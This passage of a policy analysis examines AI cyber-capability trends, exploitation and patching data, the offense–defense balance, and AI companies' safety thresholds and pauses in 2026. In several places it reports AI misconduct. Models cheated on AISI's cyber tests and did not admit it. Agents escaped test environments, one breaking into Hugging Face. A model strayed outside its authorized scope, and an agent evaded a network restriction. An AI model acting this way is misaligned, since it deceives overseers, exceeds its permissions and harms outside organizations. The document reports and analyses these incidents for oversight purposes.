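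Epoch AI's Cyber ECI combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks using the same method as its general index. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, June 2026) estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 percent interval 3 to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months). If AISI's horizon kept pace with the index, a seven-month lead would equal one and a half doublings on the February trend, making the horizon nearly three times as long as expected.

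Epoch AI's index and AISI's series both show the two models beating the trend, but they share some evidence. The index includes AISI's short tasks and simulated networks, and the networks were among the benchmarks where Mythos Preview gained most. Mythos Preview also gained a lot on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which don't come from AISI, so the agreement is still some evidence that the models beat the trend, though rather weaker than two independent confirmations.

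Epoch AI also explains that some people thought Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5 because they were relying on tests of an early version. Anthropic had given its partners a stronger version on April 7, but AISI didn't publish results for it until May. Even with special access, the government institute was measuring a weaker model than the one already in use.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, disagrees that there was a jump. In *The AI Security Landscape*, it maintains that models such as Mythos and GPT-5.5 follow a longstanding trend. Whether that is right depends on which trend it means. The two models were far above the eight-month doubling trend that AISI estimated in November 2025. Refitting the curve after each new model brings the curve closer to the latest one, so anyone who does this will see fewer jumps than someone who wrote down a forecast beforehand.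 The earlier forecast is the fairer test for a signpost, because a government would have been relying on it.

### The same skill on both sides

Growing attack capability is a leading indicator, because models acquire the skill before criminals learn to use it and well before damage appears in crime figures. But it doesn't show the offense–defense balance, since defenders can use the same skill to find and fix their own flaws.

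AISI reports that it used frontier models to look for weaknesses in its own research platform. With less than £150 worth of tokens, one model found a five-step route by which an ordinary user could have reached other users' data. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed this route. The skill was much like the one AISI tests on simulated networks, but here it helped the owner of the system.

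Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills, and they may have grown at different rates. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly better at exploiting flaws but saw less evidence that it was better at finding them. The maintainers of curl, heavily audited software that several AI scanners had already checked, got one minor flaw and four false positives from the model. Other companies reported far more flaws, though Project Glasswing probably also led to much more spending on the search.

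Attackers use exploits, but defenders can also use them to prove that a suspected flaw is real, which saves them from chasing false reports. The benchmarks don't show which use matters more, so it's unclear whether attackers have gained more than defenders. Only one benchmark in Epoch AI's index is explicitly about defense, and it tests whether models can write rules that detect attacks.

The cyber horizon is likely to rise whichever side is gaining. Suppose it would double within six months in 90 percent of worlds where attackers gain more and in 80 percent of worlds where defenders gain more. Seeing it double would then raise an analyst's probability that attackers are gaining more from 50 percent to only 53 percent, a likelihood ratio of about 1.1. To tell which side is gaining more, the analyst also has to measure how quickly defenders use the new capability and repair the vulnerabilities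 it finds. The cyber horizon is more useful for deciding how soon defenders need to finish those repairs.

### Warning time and false alarms

AISI published the Zero Energy result almost three months after GPT-6 Astra came out in early September, which was late for anyone who needed proof before acting. Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh of the NCSC, citing AISI, puts open models four to six months behind the frontier. On that estimate, an open model as capable as GPT-6 Astra could appear between January and March 2027, one to three months after the result was published. Defenders who need six months for repairs would have had to start between July and September 2026.

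Planners would have had to rely on a forecast, and forecasts for 2026 consistently predicted slower progress than occurred. Because the errors were in the same direction, planners can correct for them. A planner who works from AISI's published doubling time should treat the resulting date as the latest plausible one and prepare for an earlier one, though this raises the chance of preparing too early if progress slows.

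False alarms can arise in several ways. A single strong model may beat the trend without starting a new one, and in May AISI couldn't tell which had happened. The autumn results favor a faster trend, but they come from different tests and so can't be placed on the same curve. Cheating can also inflate scores. AISI found that every model it checked for cheating in its cyber tests had tried to cheat, and that models didn't reliably admit it when asked. A larger token budget also raises scores, so a difference in budgets can look like progress between equally good models.

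False reassurance is the bigger problem once models exhaust the test. The longest of AISI's short tasks takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Within the token limit, Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. Like METR's suite, the test now gives little more than a lower bound for the strongest models. AISI says it couldn't calculate a time horizon at all without the limit, so the series depends partly on a restriction that hides how capable the models are. If the curve flattened now, an analyst couldn't tell whether progress had slowed or the tasks had run out.

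Harder tests take time to build, and AISI spent five months on Zero Energy. Even at the February rate, the horizon more than doubles in that time, so a test set just beyond today's best model would be out of date by the time it was finished. Pass-or-fail results also give little warning of progress. Zero Energy went from no successes to all successes between one generation of models and the next. On The Last Ones, by contrast, the average number of steps completed was rising before any model finished.

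Cost is one measure that can keep improving after success rates reach 100 percent. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both have perfect records on the Zero Energy test, but Help Net Security reports that a typical successful run cost $429 and took 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra, compared with $168 and 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore afford about two and a half times as many attempts with the newer model.

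## Whether cyber defenders are keeping up

Cheaper and more skillful attacks do more harm only if defenders fail to keep pace. Benchmarks like AISI's can't show whether defenders are keeping pace, because both sides can use the same skills. The offense–defense balance is visible in how long flaws stay open to attack, how many of them attackers exploit, and how much victims lose. By late 2026 these outcomes were mixed. Organizations had become slower to install fixes and attackers were exploiting more flaws, but the number of flaws exploited had grown much more slowly than the number discovered.

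### Days of exposure

When a software maker publishes a fix, it also shows attackers where the flaw was. Customers then need time to install the fix (patching), and attackers need time to build an attack (an exploit). If both clocks start when the fix comes out,

exposure = patching time − time to first exploit

An organization is exposed from the time an attack exists until it patches, so it has no exposure if it patches first. If patching takes 30 days and attackers need five days to develop an attack, the organization is exposed for 25 days. If AI cuts patching to ten days and the attackers' work to one, exposure falls to nine days, even though attackers have become five times as fast and the organization only three times. Exposure falls when defenders save more days than attackers do, and here defenders saved 20 while attackers saved four. If patching had fallen only to 27 days, exposure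 would have risen to 26.

Attackers who wait for the fix can save at most the five days they started with. To gain more, they have to find flaws before defenders do. Such a flaw is called a zero-day, and its time to first exploit is negative. If attacks begin seven days before the fix, an organization that patches ten days after the fix is exposed for 17 days.

Total exposure also depends on how many flaws are exploited. Ten exploited flaws a year at 25 days each make 250 days of exposure, while 30 at nine days each make 270. An organization can therefore reduce its exposure to each flaw and still have more total exposure over the year.

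People ultimately care about losses, but losses also depend on how many people choose to attack. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* objects that deaths in conflict don't measure the military balance, and cyber losses have a similar weakness, since a year of low losses may reflect strong defenses or attackers who were busy elsewhere. Exposure time is less sensitive to motive because a single attacker is enough to start it.

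### When more effort helps attackers

What happens to the balance if both sides put in more effort? Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, answer with a small model. A system contains N undiscovered flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random, and the defender fixes whatever it finds. The expected number of zero-days left to the attacker is

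zero-days = A × (N − D) / N

If a program has ten flaws, the attacker gets an average of 0.9 zero-days when each side finds one flaw, 2.5 when each finds five, 1.6 when each finds eight, and none when each finds all ten. More effort by both sides helps attackers at first, because the two sides tend to find different flaws, and later helps defenders, because they have missed few flaws. AI that makes flaws easier to find acts like extra effort on both sides. Garfinkel and Dafoe add that similar tools may find the same flaws, which favors defenders, and that defenders win in the long run only if they find flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones.

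The result depends heavily on the assumption that defenders fix everything they find. If they fix only a share f in time, fD replaces D in the formula, and with equal effort the number of usable flaws peaks when each side has found N/(2f). At f = 0.7, the peak comes after each side has found about seven flaws out of ten, and the attacker can still use three out of ten when both sides have found them all. If f is one-half or less, the sides run out of flaws to find before the number of usable ones would start to fall. Whether AI ends up helping defenders could therefore depend more on how many flaws they fix in time than on how many they find.

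Forecasters disagree about whether AI will help attackers or defenders first. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* describes, in its subtitle, short-term opportunities for offense and a long-term advantage for defense, which matches the model. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) found that AI had helped defenders so far but that future frontier models could tip the balance toward attackers.

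Andrew Lohn of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubts that there is a single offense-defense balance to forecast. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments for an attacker's advantage, nine for a defender's and 48 claims about the character of cyber conflict, then examined how AI would affect each. The balance might refer to what each side spends, the damage done, the power to coerce, or inconvenience such as having to remember thirty passwords, and AI could move these in different directions. If AI made all cyber work cheaper, defenders would save more because they spend more, but attackers might launch more attacks.

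In the policy brief *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) argues that defenders need reliability above all, since a faulty patch can do as much damage as the attack it was meant to prevent. Attackers can tolerate errors but depend on novelty, so an AI that is inventive but unreliable helps them more than it helps defenders. Lohn expects AI to harden systems overall as long as flaws aren't discovered faster than defenders can respond. Installing fixes often means taking systems offline, so he recommends funding ways to patch them while they run.

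The brief also called layered defenses promising against large numbers of intelligent attackers. But by December 2025, according to CSET's *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025), he saw AI-assisted hacking as a sign that such layers may break down against attackers who adapt and work at scale.

### A scorecard for defenders

In *Are Cyber Defenders Winning?* (2025), Jason Healey, a former White House cyber official, and Tarang Jain, both at Columbia University, sort the indicators into threat (whether attackers are having a harder time), vulnerability (whether software is harder to break into) and consequence (whether incidents and losses are falling). For each, they write down what they would expect to see if defenders were gaining, then look for existing data. They trust trends more than exact values, and trust a trend more when several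 sources with different data agree on it.

In July 2025, Healey and Jain found that defenders were making progress on threat and vulnerability but not on consequence. The share of applications without any of ten common, serious web flaws had risen from 32 percent in 2020 to 52 percent. But the median loss per incident was about 15 times as high as in 2008. The largest companies had become a third less likely to suffer an incident, while small businesses had become twice as likely. Healey and Jain suggest that stronger defenses drive out weak attackers and leave fewer but more dangerous ones. Losses may also rise because businesses depend more on computers.

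Some of the encouraging trends have reversed in newer data. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports figures from investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response company. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) covers the telecom company Verizon's annual breach report.

| Indicator | Found by Healey and Jain | Newer reading |
|---|---|---|
| Time intruders go unnoticed | Over 400 days in 2011, about a dozen recently | 14 days in 2025, up from 11 in 2024 |
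| Victims that detect an intrusion themselves | A rising share | 52 percent in 2025, up from 43 percent |
| Time to fix serious flaws | 112 days in 2017, 37 recently | 43 days, up from 32 |

The rows come from different companies, so changes within a cell mean more than differences between cells.

One of their indicators, the average time to exploit a newly disclosed flaw, is ambiguous. Google found that it fell from 63 days in 2018 to five in 2023. Healey and Jain see this as good news because quicker patching may be forcing attackers to hurry, but the time would also fall if attackers had simply become better. The exposure formula helps distinguish these explanations. Over roughly the same period, fixing times fell by 75 days and exploitation times by 58, so exposure fell from about 49 days to 32. This supports their optimism up to about 2024, though the fixing times come from a company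 that tests its customers' defenses and may not match ordinary patching.

### Exploitation and patching in 2026

At least four groups measure how quickly attackers act, and their results differ enormously. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives Google's figures over time. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era* (2026) cites the Zero Day Clock, an online dashboard. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) uses records from VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws. The *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* from Rapid7, another security company, measures how long flaws take to reach the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog of CISA, the U.S. cybersecurity agency.

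| Who keeps the series | What the clock measures | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Release of a fix to first attack (mean) | 63 days in 2018, −1 in 2024, −7 in 2025 |
| Zero Day Clock | Public disclosure to confirmed attack (average) | One week in 2025, one day in 2026 |
| VulnCheck | Publication to known exploitation (median) | 120 days in 2025, 80 in early 2026 |
| Rapid7 | Time to listing by CISA (median) | Down from 8.5 days to 5 |

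All four point toward faster exploitation, but each has a bias. A few zero-days that attackers used for months can pull a mean far below zero. Rapid7 measures the time until CISA lists a flaw, so faster listing by CISA would look like faster exploitation. VulnCheck's median falls when many new flaws are published, even if attackers take just as long to exploit each one, because more of the flaws available to exploit are recent. VulnCheck's other figures suggest that this happened. The number of flaws exploited within 31 days of publication was about 200, in line with the previous two years, and the share exploited on or before publication fell from 29 to 23 percent.

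Google and VulnCheck also disagree about how much exploitation has grown. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google recorded 141 exploited flaws from January to August 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, so its monthly rate rose by two-thirds. VulnCheck counted 495 in the first half of 2026, against 884 in all of 2025 according to its *2026 State of Exploitation* (2026), so its monthly rate rose by only about 12 percent.

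A third of VulnCheck's flaws affected website-management software, mostly plugins for WordPress. Google's shorter list probably contains more of the flaws that matter to large organizations. The number of flaws that Google rates high-risk rose from 28 in all of 2025 to 75 in eight months, about four times as many per month. Judging by Google's figures, attackers also went from exploiting two or three already-disclosed flaws a month to six or seven. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to study fixes and turn them into exploits.

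CISA's catalog is a weaker measure of attacks. It grew by about 20 percent in 2025, according to heise online's *CISA catalog of attacked vulnerabilities grew by 20 percent in 2025*, but that growth partly reflects which flaws the agency chose to list. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck saw attackers exploit 61 flaws on decoy machines, and CISA had listed only 12 of them. Published counts of CISA's additions also differ. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* gives 82 for that half-year, while SecPod's *What Attackers Actually Exploited* gives 75 for April to June alone. Both could be right only if CISA had added seven in the first three months, so the two companies are probably counting different things.

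The evidence on patching is clearer, and worse for defenders. In Verizon's data on 13,000 organizations, the median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 to 43 days, and the share of CISA-listed flaws that organizations had fully fixed fell from 38 to 26 percent. Verizon blames the growing number of flaws, and the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* notes that the median organization in the same data faced about 50 percent more critical flaws than a year earlier. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports a median of 87 days for known exploited flaws, about twice Verizon's figure. The typical patching time is therefore uncertain, and any median understates the danger because an intruder needs only one unpatched machine.

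Combining Verizon's patching times with Google's exploitation times gives an exposure of about 33 days in 2024 and 50 in 2025. This estimate is rough because it mixes a median with a mean and covers two different sets of flaws. Slower patching accounts for 11 of the 17 added days, and faster exploitation for the other six. The AI models of 2026 can't explain the increase, because Verizon's data end in October 2025.

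### Flaws that AI finds

The discovery of software flaws has clearly sped up. Google counted 5,045 newly disclosed flaws in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. Half of the flaws that Google thinks AI discovered would let an attacker run code remotely on the victim's machine, compared with 26 percent of the rest. Google's researchers attribute this difference largely to companies pointing their AI tools at sensitive systems. The public record undercounts the flaws AI finds because it has no standard label for them and cloud companies often fix their own flaws without announcing them.

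Attackers don't seem to exploit flaws found by AI more often than other flaws. Of the 1,061 flaws that Garrity could attribute to AI, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3 percent, close to the 1.4 percent rate for all flaws. Because 14 is a small number, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.2 percent. The count also covers only flaws that defenders published, so it leaves out any that attackers found with AI and kept secret.

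The bottleneck for defenders seems to be repairing flaws. Anthropic announced 23,019 findings from Project Glasswing, but Garrity could trace only 126 to a published flaw, one of which attackers had exploited. More than 150 findings had passed Anthropic's own disclosure deadline without appearing in its public ledger. Garrity concludes that the warnings about AI-assisted discovery were overhyped. The numbers fit equally well with a backlog of thousands of findings waiting to be checked and fixed. The Center for Internet Security says such backlogs have forced bug bounty programs, including curl's, to close. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, these are signs of a low f.

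### Attacks that AI carries out

Kutscher doesn't consider 2025 the year when AI directly caused breaches. Clearer cases came the following year. At the end of August 2026, four days after the makers of the print-management software PaperCut published a security advisory, an attacker set AI agents to work on it. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World's Cyber Defense Window* reports that the agents broke into a real victim less than four hours after starting work and eventually compromised 395 organizations in 48 countries. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an essay published by a venture capital firm, says the agents used a cheap open-weight model. So attackers don't need to wait for open models to reach the frontier to exploit flaws whose fixes are already public.

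The attacker gained full administrative control at only 12 of the 395 organizations in the campaign, and a firewall stopped at least one attempt. The security company GreyNoise could reconstruct the campaign because it found the attacker's workspace. Google likewise learned of a system called exploit_agent because its operators had left a server exposed. The system was built to compare code before and after a fix and to attack without human approval at each step. Careful attackers leave less evidence, so recorded cases are a lower bound on the number of AI-enabled attacks. Security companies also have a commercial interest in publicizing these cases.

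Defenders sometimes respond at machine speed too. When an AI model broke out of a test environment and into the network of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company detected it almost instantly with the help of its own AI agents, according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative. Defenders were slower when AI agents attacked a Dutch vulnerability-disclosure institute in September. They detected the agents within 19 minutes but took 19 hours to begin responding and nine more to contain them. A faster decision to respond would have saved most of a day, far more than better detection could have. Dick O'Brien of the security company Symantec, cited in Infosecurity Magazine, advises organizations to measure how quickly they can block an attack rather than how quickly they patch. In the exposure formula, that means replacing patching time with the time to any measure that closes the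 attack route.

### Early access for defenders

Companies can change these readings by giving defenders an AI model first, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing and OpenAI does with its Daybreak program. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model with ten flaws, if both sides get the tool at the same time and find six each, attackers are left with 2.4 zero-days on average. If defenders find six while attackers have found only two, attackers are left with 0.8. If attackers later find six, the average returns to 2.4 unless defenders have used the time to find and fix more.

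Early access also carries a risk, because every published fix reveals a flaw that attackers may not have known about. In 2005 the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that attackers rarely find the flaws that defenders find, so looking for them does little good. A rough calculation shows when he would be right. An attacker who secretly found a flaw might use it for a year. If defenders publish a fix instead, and attackers exploit the flaw within four days, as one group did in 2026 with a flaw that AI had found in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, an organization that takes 43 days to patch is exposed for 39 days. Publishing then reduces expected exposure only if the chance that an attacker would have found the flaw exceeds 39/365, or about 11 percent. That threshold is for the worst case, in which attackers do exploit the published flaw. Google saw them exploit only one in 431 of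 the flaws disclosed in 2026, so the threshold for a typical flaw is far lower. AI should also strengthen the case for publishing, because attackers who use similar models are more likely to find the same flaws.

The partners, who tend to be large software makers, benefit first, and everyone else benefits only through updates. If a small hospital takes three months to install those updates, attackers can exploit the published flaws long before the hospital is protected.

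Early access therefore makes the signposts harder to interpret. A surge in disclosed flaws may mean that a program is working. A quiet period after a powerful model appears may last only while access stays restricted, so it would be weak evidence about the balance between attackers and defenders once an open model is as capable. An analyst could isolate the program's effect by comparing exposure in the partners' software with that in similar software outside the program, starting from the date access began.

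### Biology and war

Cyber data arrive sooner and in greater quantity than data on other kinds of attack, so strategists may want to read the balance in biology or war from them. Garfinkel and Dafoe's analysis gives reasons not to. For more effort to end up helping defenders, a defender has to be able to stop attacks wherever it has full coverage, and has to be able to cover everything. Software can meet both conditions in principle. Missile defense probably can't, because interceptors sometimes miss and would get in each other's way if a defender tried to fill the sky with them. If A missiles face D interceptors, each interceptor hits with probability P, and each surviving missile strikes its target with probability Q, then

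expected strikes = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

With P at 0.8 and Q at 0.5, ten missiles against ten interceptors produce one strike, and 100 against 100 produce ten. Doubling both sides' forces doubles the damage at every scale, so increasing both equally never begins to favor defense.

Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work. The nearest equivalent of a patch for a pathogen is a vaccine, which has to be developed, tested, manufactured and delivered to people one at a time. AI might greatly speed up development but barely speed up delivery, so patching time in the exposure formula would stay long even if AI helped attackers and defenders equally. Mistakes would also do more harm, because a pandemic's effects are large and can't be fully reversed, whereas Lohn notes that many people consider the effects of cyberattacks so far to have been small and reversible.

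Evidence from cybercrime may not carry over to cyber conflict between states. An analysis in Lawfare describes an "Automation Gap" that widens as the stakes rise. Large organizations have more data for defensive AI to learn from, so AI makes the least difference where governments attack well-protected targets. If that is right, the PaperCut campaign is better evidence about schools, which made up half its victims, than about military networks.

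### How late the figures arrive

Outcome data lag events, some by more than a year. Verizon's 2026 report, published in May, covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025. If attackers gained a lasting advantage in January 2027, it would probably first appear in Verizon's figures in May 2028. Google's count is much faster, and its data to the end of August 2026 were public by October 1. But an analyst might still need three months of data to see a trend and another month for publication. If an open model as capable as GPT-6 Astra appeared between January and March 2027 and exploitation doubled at once, the trend would be visible in Google's data between May and July. A six-month repair program begun then would finish around the end of the year. Outcome data therefore arrive too late to prompt such a program, though they can show whether one that began earlier is working.

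Data series that update quickly also make the most recent period look safer than it will later, because attacks on a flaw often come to light months after its publication. By VulnCheck's count, the share of published flaws that attackers exploit fell from 2.7 percent in late 2023 to 1.4 percent in early 2026, but the number of exploited flaws rose. The share fell mostly because the number of published flaws grew so fast.

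The fastest attacks tend to cause false alarms. The first reported attacks on PHP2Shell, a set of flaws in the programming language PHP, came 19 minutes after researchers disclosed it in October 2026. As companies disclose more flaws, the quickest attack on record will get quicker even if attackers don't improve. The Zero Day Clock projects that the average time to attack will fall from a day to a minute in 2027. For an organization that patches in 43 days, that would raise exposure from 42 days to 43. It would matter more to one that patches in three days, the most urgent deadline in CISA's current guidance, because its exposure would rise from two days to three.

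None of the series measures exposure directly, because the groups that time attacks and the groups that time repairs study different flaws. Verizon has the repair times and Google has the attack times. If they published both for the same flaws every quarter, split by organization size, an analyst could see within months whether exposure was growing at small organizations, large ones or both.

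## Who sees the signposts and who would act on them

Anyone can read a survey of patching times, but most of the evidence about takeoff speed, and much of the evidence about leads, is inside the AI companies. Governments could act on everyone's behalf, but they see mainly what companies release or choose to share. Companies see more and can act within days, but they interpret their own evidence and decide what it requires them to do. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that it had reached one of its own most serious thresholds, and each decided for itself when that had happened and what should follow.

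### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for handling catastrophic risks, contained something close to a trigger until February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable, although a footnote let the company loosen its safeguards if rivals didn't have equivalent ones. Version 3.0 dropped the commitment. Anthropic had concluded that pausing on its own could make the world less safe, because less careful rivals would take the lead.

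The policy now separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. According to Williams and Freund's GovAI analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company will adopt stronger safeguards than its current ones only if other companies do so or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, which leaves the decision open rather than tying it to a trigger set in advance.

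The threshold most relevant to takeoff speed concerns automated research. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company reaches it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation. Doubling the pace is a demanding test because progress compounds. If computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and at double the pace it would be 81-fold (9 × 9) rather than 18-fold.

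Reaching the threshold commits Anthropic to pursue ambitious security research, log all critical AI development, and have AI search the logs for threats from staff or other AI systems. It must also examine its models' behavior more systematically and become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them. An independent expert must review its reports on this work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met the goal on safeguards on October 6, at least for its defenses against biological weapons. These measures are useful, but none slows development. The policy also describes a standard for keeping the risk reliably low, which includes a strong argument that neither state-backed thieves nor the company's own chief executive could use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic recommends that standard to the industry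 but doesn't promise to meet it alone.

Anthropic used the prospectus for its planned public share sale to announce that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the warnings Anthropic filed with the U.S. securities regulator. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not recognize a significant acceleration until afterward. On November 2, it added that this had already happened once and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed in current models. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

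Counting expectations gives earlier warning, because benchmark scores rise only after the research behind them is finished. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. Anthropic hasn't disclosed which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, and its forecasts were among the material that METR couldn't publish.

The declaration may also have come late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had already crossed the threshold, although Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean toward thinking they hadn't. If they had, the declaration came almost four months late. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, so any delay probably did little harm, but a similar delay with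 stronger models could do much more harm.

Investors can sue over a prospectus that leaves out an important fact, which may explain why the declaration appeared there. If so, securities law prompted a safety reading before the safety policy did. A listed company has to keep updating its risk warnings, so investors could become a regular source of such readings. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* (2026), a Romanian news report, says the founders also told investors that safe development might require slowing AI capability growth. But Anthropic did not slow down when it made the November declaration. It was still "evaluating the implications" and promised further reports.

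### Measuring a clear lead

A commitment that depends on a clear lead needs a way to measure the lead. The policy's table of thresholds gives no figure for a clear lead in months or points, and no company appears to have published a method for measuring one.

Public scores would have been little help in 2026, since Anthropic led OpenAI by less than one ECI point in August and OpenAI moved ahead in September. Unreleased models make the comparison harder, because Anthropic can test its own but not OpenAI's. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October.

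Suppose two companies have equally capable models, and each uses its models privately for three months before release. Each compares its own best private model with its rival's best public one and finds itself three months ahead. If both believed this result, both would think they could pause without falling behind, but if each assumes that the other also has a better private model, neither thinks it has a lead. Both conclusions are reasonable, so a company that would rather not pause can always conclude that it has no lead.

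An evaluator with access to both companies' private models could settle this by running the same tests on them. It could tell each company only whether the gap exceeded an agreed size, which would reveal little about how the other's models work. METR's autumn assessment couldn't make this comparison because it covered only Anthropic.

### OpenAI's levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates models by dangerous capability. In its April 2025 version, a model rated High in biology, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model rated Critical also needs them during development. One sign of Critical self-improvement is that OpenAI makes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's threshold is far lower, and doubling the pace of progress would reach it. A government therefore can't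 compare the two companies by asking which has declared that it reached its threshold.

OpenAI's framework also allows it to relax its requirements, under certain conditions, if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Each company's safety policy therefore depends partly on what the other does. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach, so its definitions may change too.

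*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposes two common thresholds, drawing on a workshop of 20 people. Its contributors include researchers from Chinese and Western universities and laboratories, which matters for any signpost that both sides might accept.

A company reaches the first threshold, the automation of most internal research, when giving up its AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its engineers and researchers. OpenAI's staff survey comes close to measuring this. Its researchers said they would give up a median of 40 percent of their team's staff to keep the best coding agents. Their answers were hypothetical, but they suggest the threshold may be near. The second threshold is the point at which AI agents could reach catastrophic capabilities within about a year, with the help of only a handful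 of people and less than 100 times the computing power used to train a frontier model. Catastrophic here means able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people.

Clymer and colleagues call their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". They want companies to have safeguards ready before models reach the thresholds, and they estimate that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and rated another Critical in September. If cyber safeguards also take about two years, a company that began preparing for Critical when it reached High would have had less than a third of the time it needed.

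### Two alarms in one summer

OpenAI restricted its work twice in August 2026, once because of a measurement and once, it seems, because of an incident. The dates come mostly from OpenAI's own accounts, *Path to Astra* and a technical report on the Hugging Face breach, and also from Reuters and Axios reports.

| Date in 2026 | Cyber rating of GPT-6 Astra | Breach of Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| July 11–13 | | AI agents in a security evaluation break into Hugging Face |
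| July 16 | | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| July 20 | | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
| August 7 | OpenAI can't rule out a Critical rating and pauses work on the model that falls short of stricter controls | |
| August 18 | | OpenAI announces that it has paused some training for two weeks and is holding back its largest planned run |
| August 28 | | OpenAI starts that run |
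| September 1 | OpenAI rates the model Critical | |
| September 3 | OpenAI begins a limited release | |

The Astra case is probably the closest any AI company came to a working trigger in 2026. OpenAI had defined the Critical level in advance, and it acted when it could no longer rule out that the model had reached it, 25 days before confirming the rating. The case also shows how much a company controls when it runs its own trigger. OpenAI tested the model, wrote the stricter controls and began the release two days after rating the model Critical, though only a small group of testers got the full cyber capabilities.

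In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had not stopped its agents in response to any signpost reading before the attack. It took a week after the attack ended to trace it to its own agents, and another four weeks to announce the pause. Even in this case the causes overlap, because by August 18 OpenAI had both a breach to explain and a model that might be Critical, and either was a reason to halt training.

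In other decisions in 2026, companies mostly responded to readings by changing who could use a model, and to incidents by stopping work. OpenAI added safeguards to GPT-5.3 Codex in February because it might be High in cybersecurity, and Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to partners in April. In September, according to Reuters, OpenAI shelved a public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments in August after its models had breached outside organizations during tests. In September, OpenAI paused a much wider range of work with its most capable models after an agent in training got around a network restriction, as the Press Trust of India reported.

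In this count, readings and incidents prompted action about equally often, but the broad pauses in training followed incidents. The sample is small and leaves out anything the companies did quietly. Still, the pattern is discouraging for the use of signposts in a fast takeoff, because a takeoff would happen inside a company, during training and internal use, where readings have had the least effect.

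Incidents persuade people in a way that test scores don't. Pruet and colleagues quote a national security expert who said, "We don't have an information gap, we have a visceral belief gap." But an incident comes after some harm is done. The Hugging Face breach was evidence about whether OpenAI could contain its agents, but it revealed almost nothing about who was ahead or whether progress was accelerating.

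A company could get earlier warning by counting near misses, much as coastal planners count small floods to anticipate large ones. Suppose agents get out of their permitted environment once a week and one escape in 50 harms someone outside the company. The company would then have, on average, almost a year of weekly counts before the first such harm. It could choose a count that triggers a response and agree on that response while nobody was under pressure. This would work only if the company detected escapes that did no damage, and more capable agents may hide them better.

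### What governments can see and do

Governments have more formal power than they had a year earlier, but few have tied it to a reading.

| Actor | What it can see | Published trigger | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Documents and models that it demands from developers | Training that uses more than 10²⁵ operations | Test models, order safeguards, withdraw models from the EU market, impose fines |
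| California | Companies' regular summaries of risk from internal use, and incident reports | A serious incident | Impose fines |
| UK and U.S. testing institutes | Public models, and private ones that companies share | None | Test models, publish results, advise |
| White House | What companies share under a voluntary accord | None | Press companies to act, propose laws, control chip exports |
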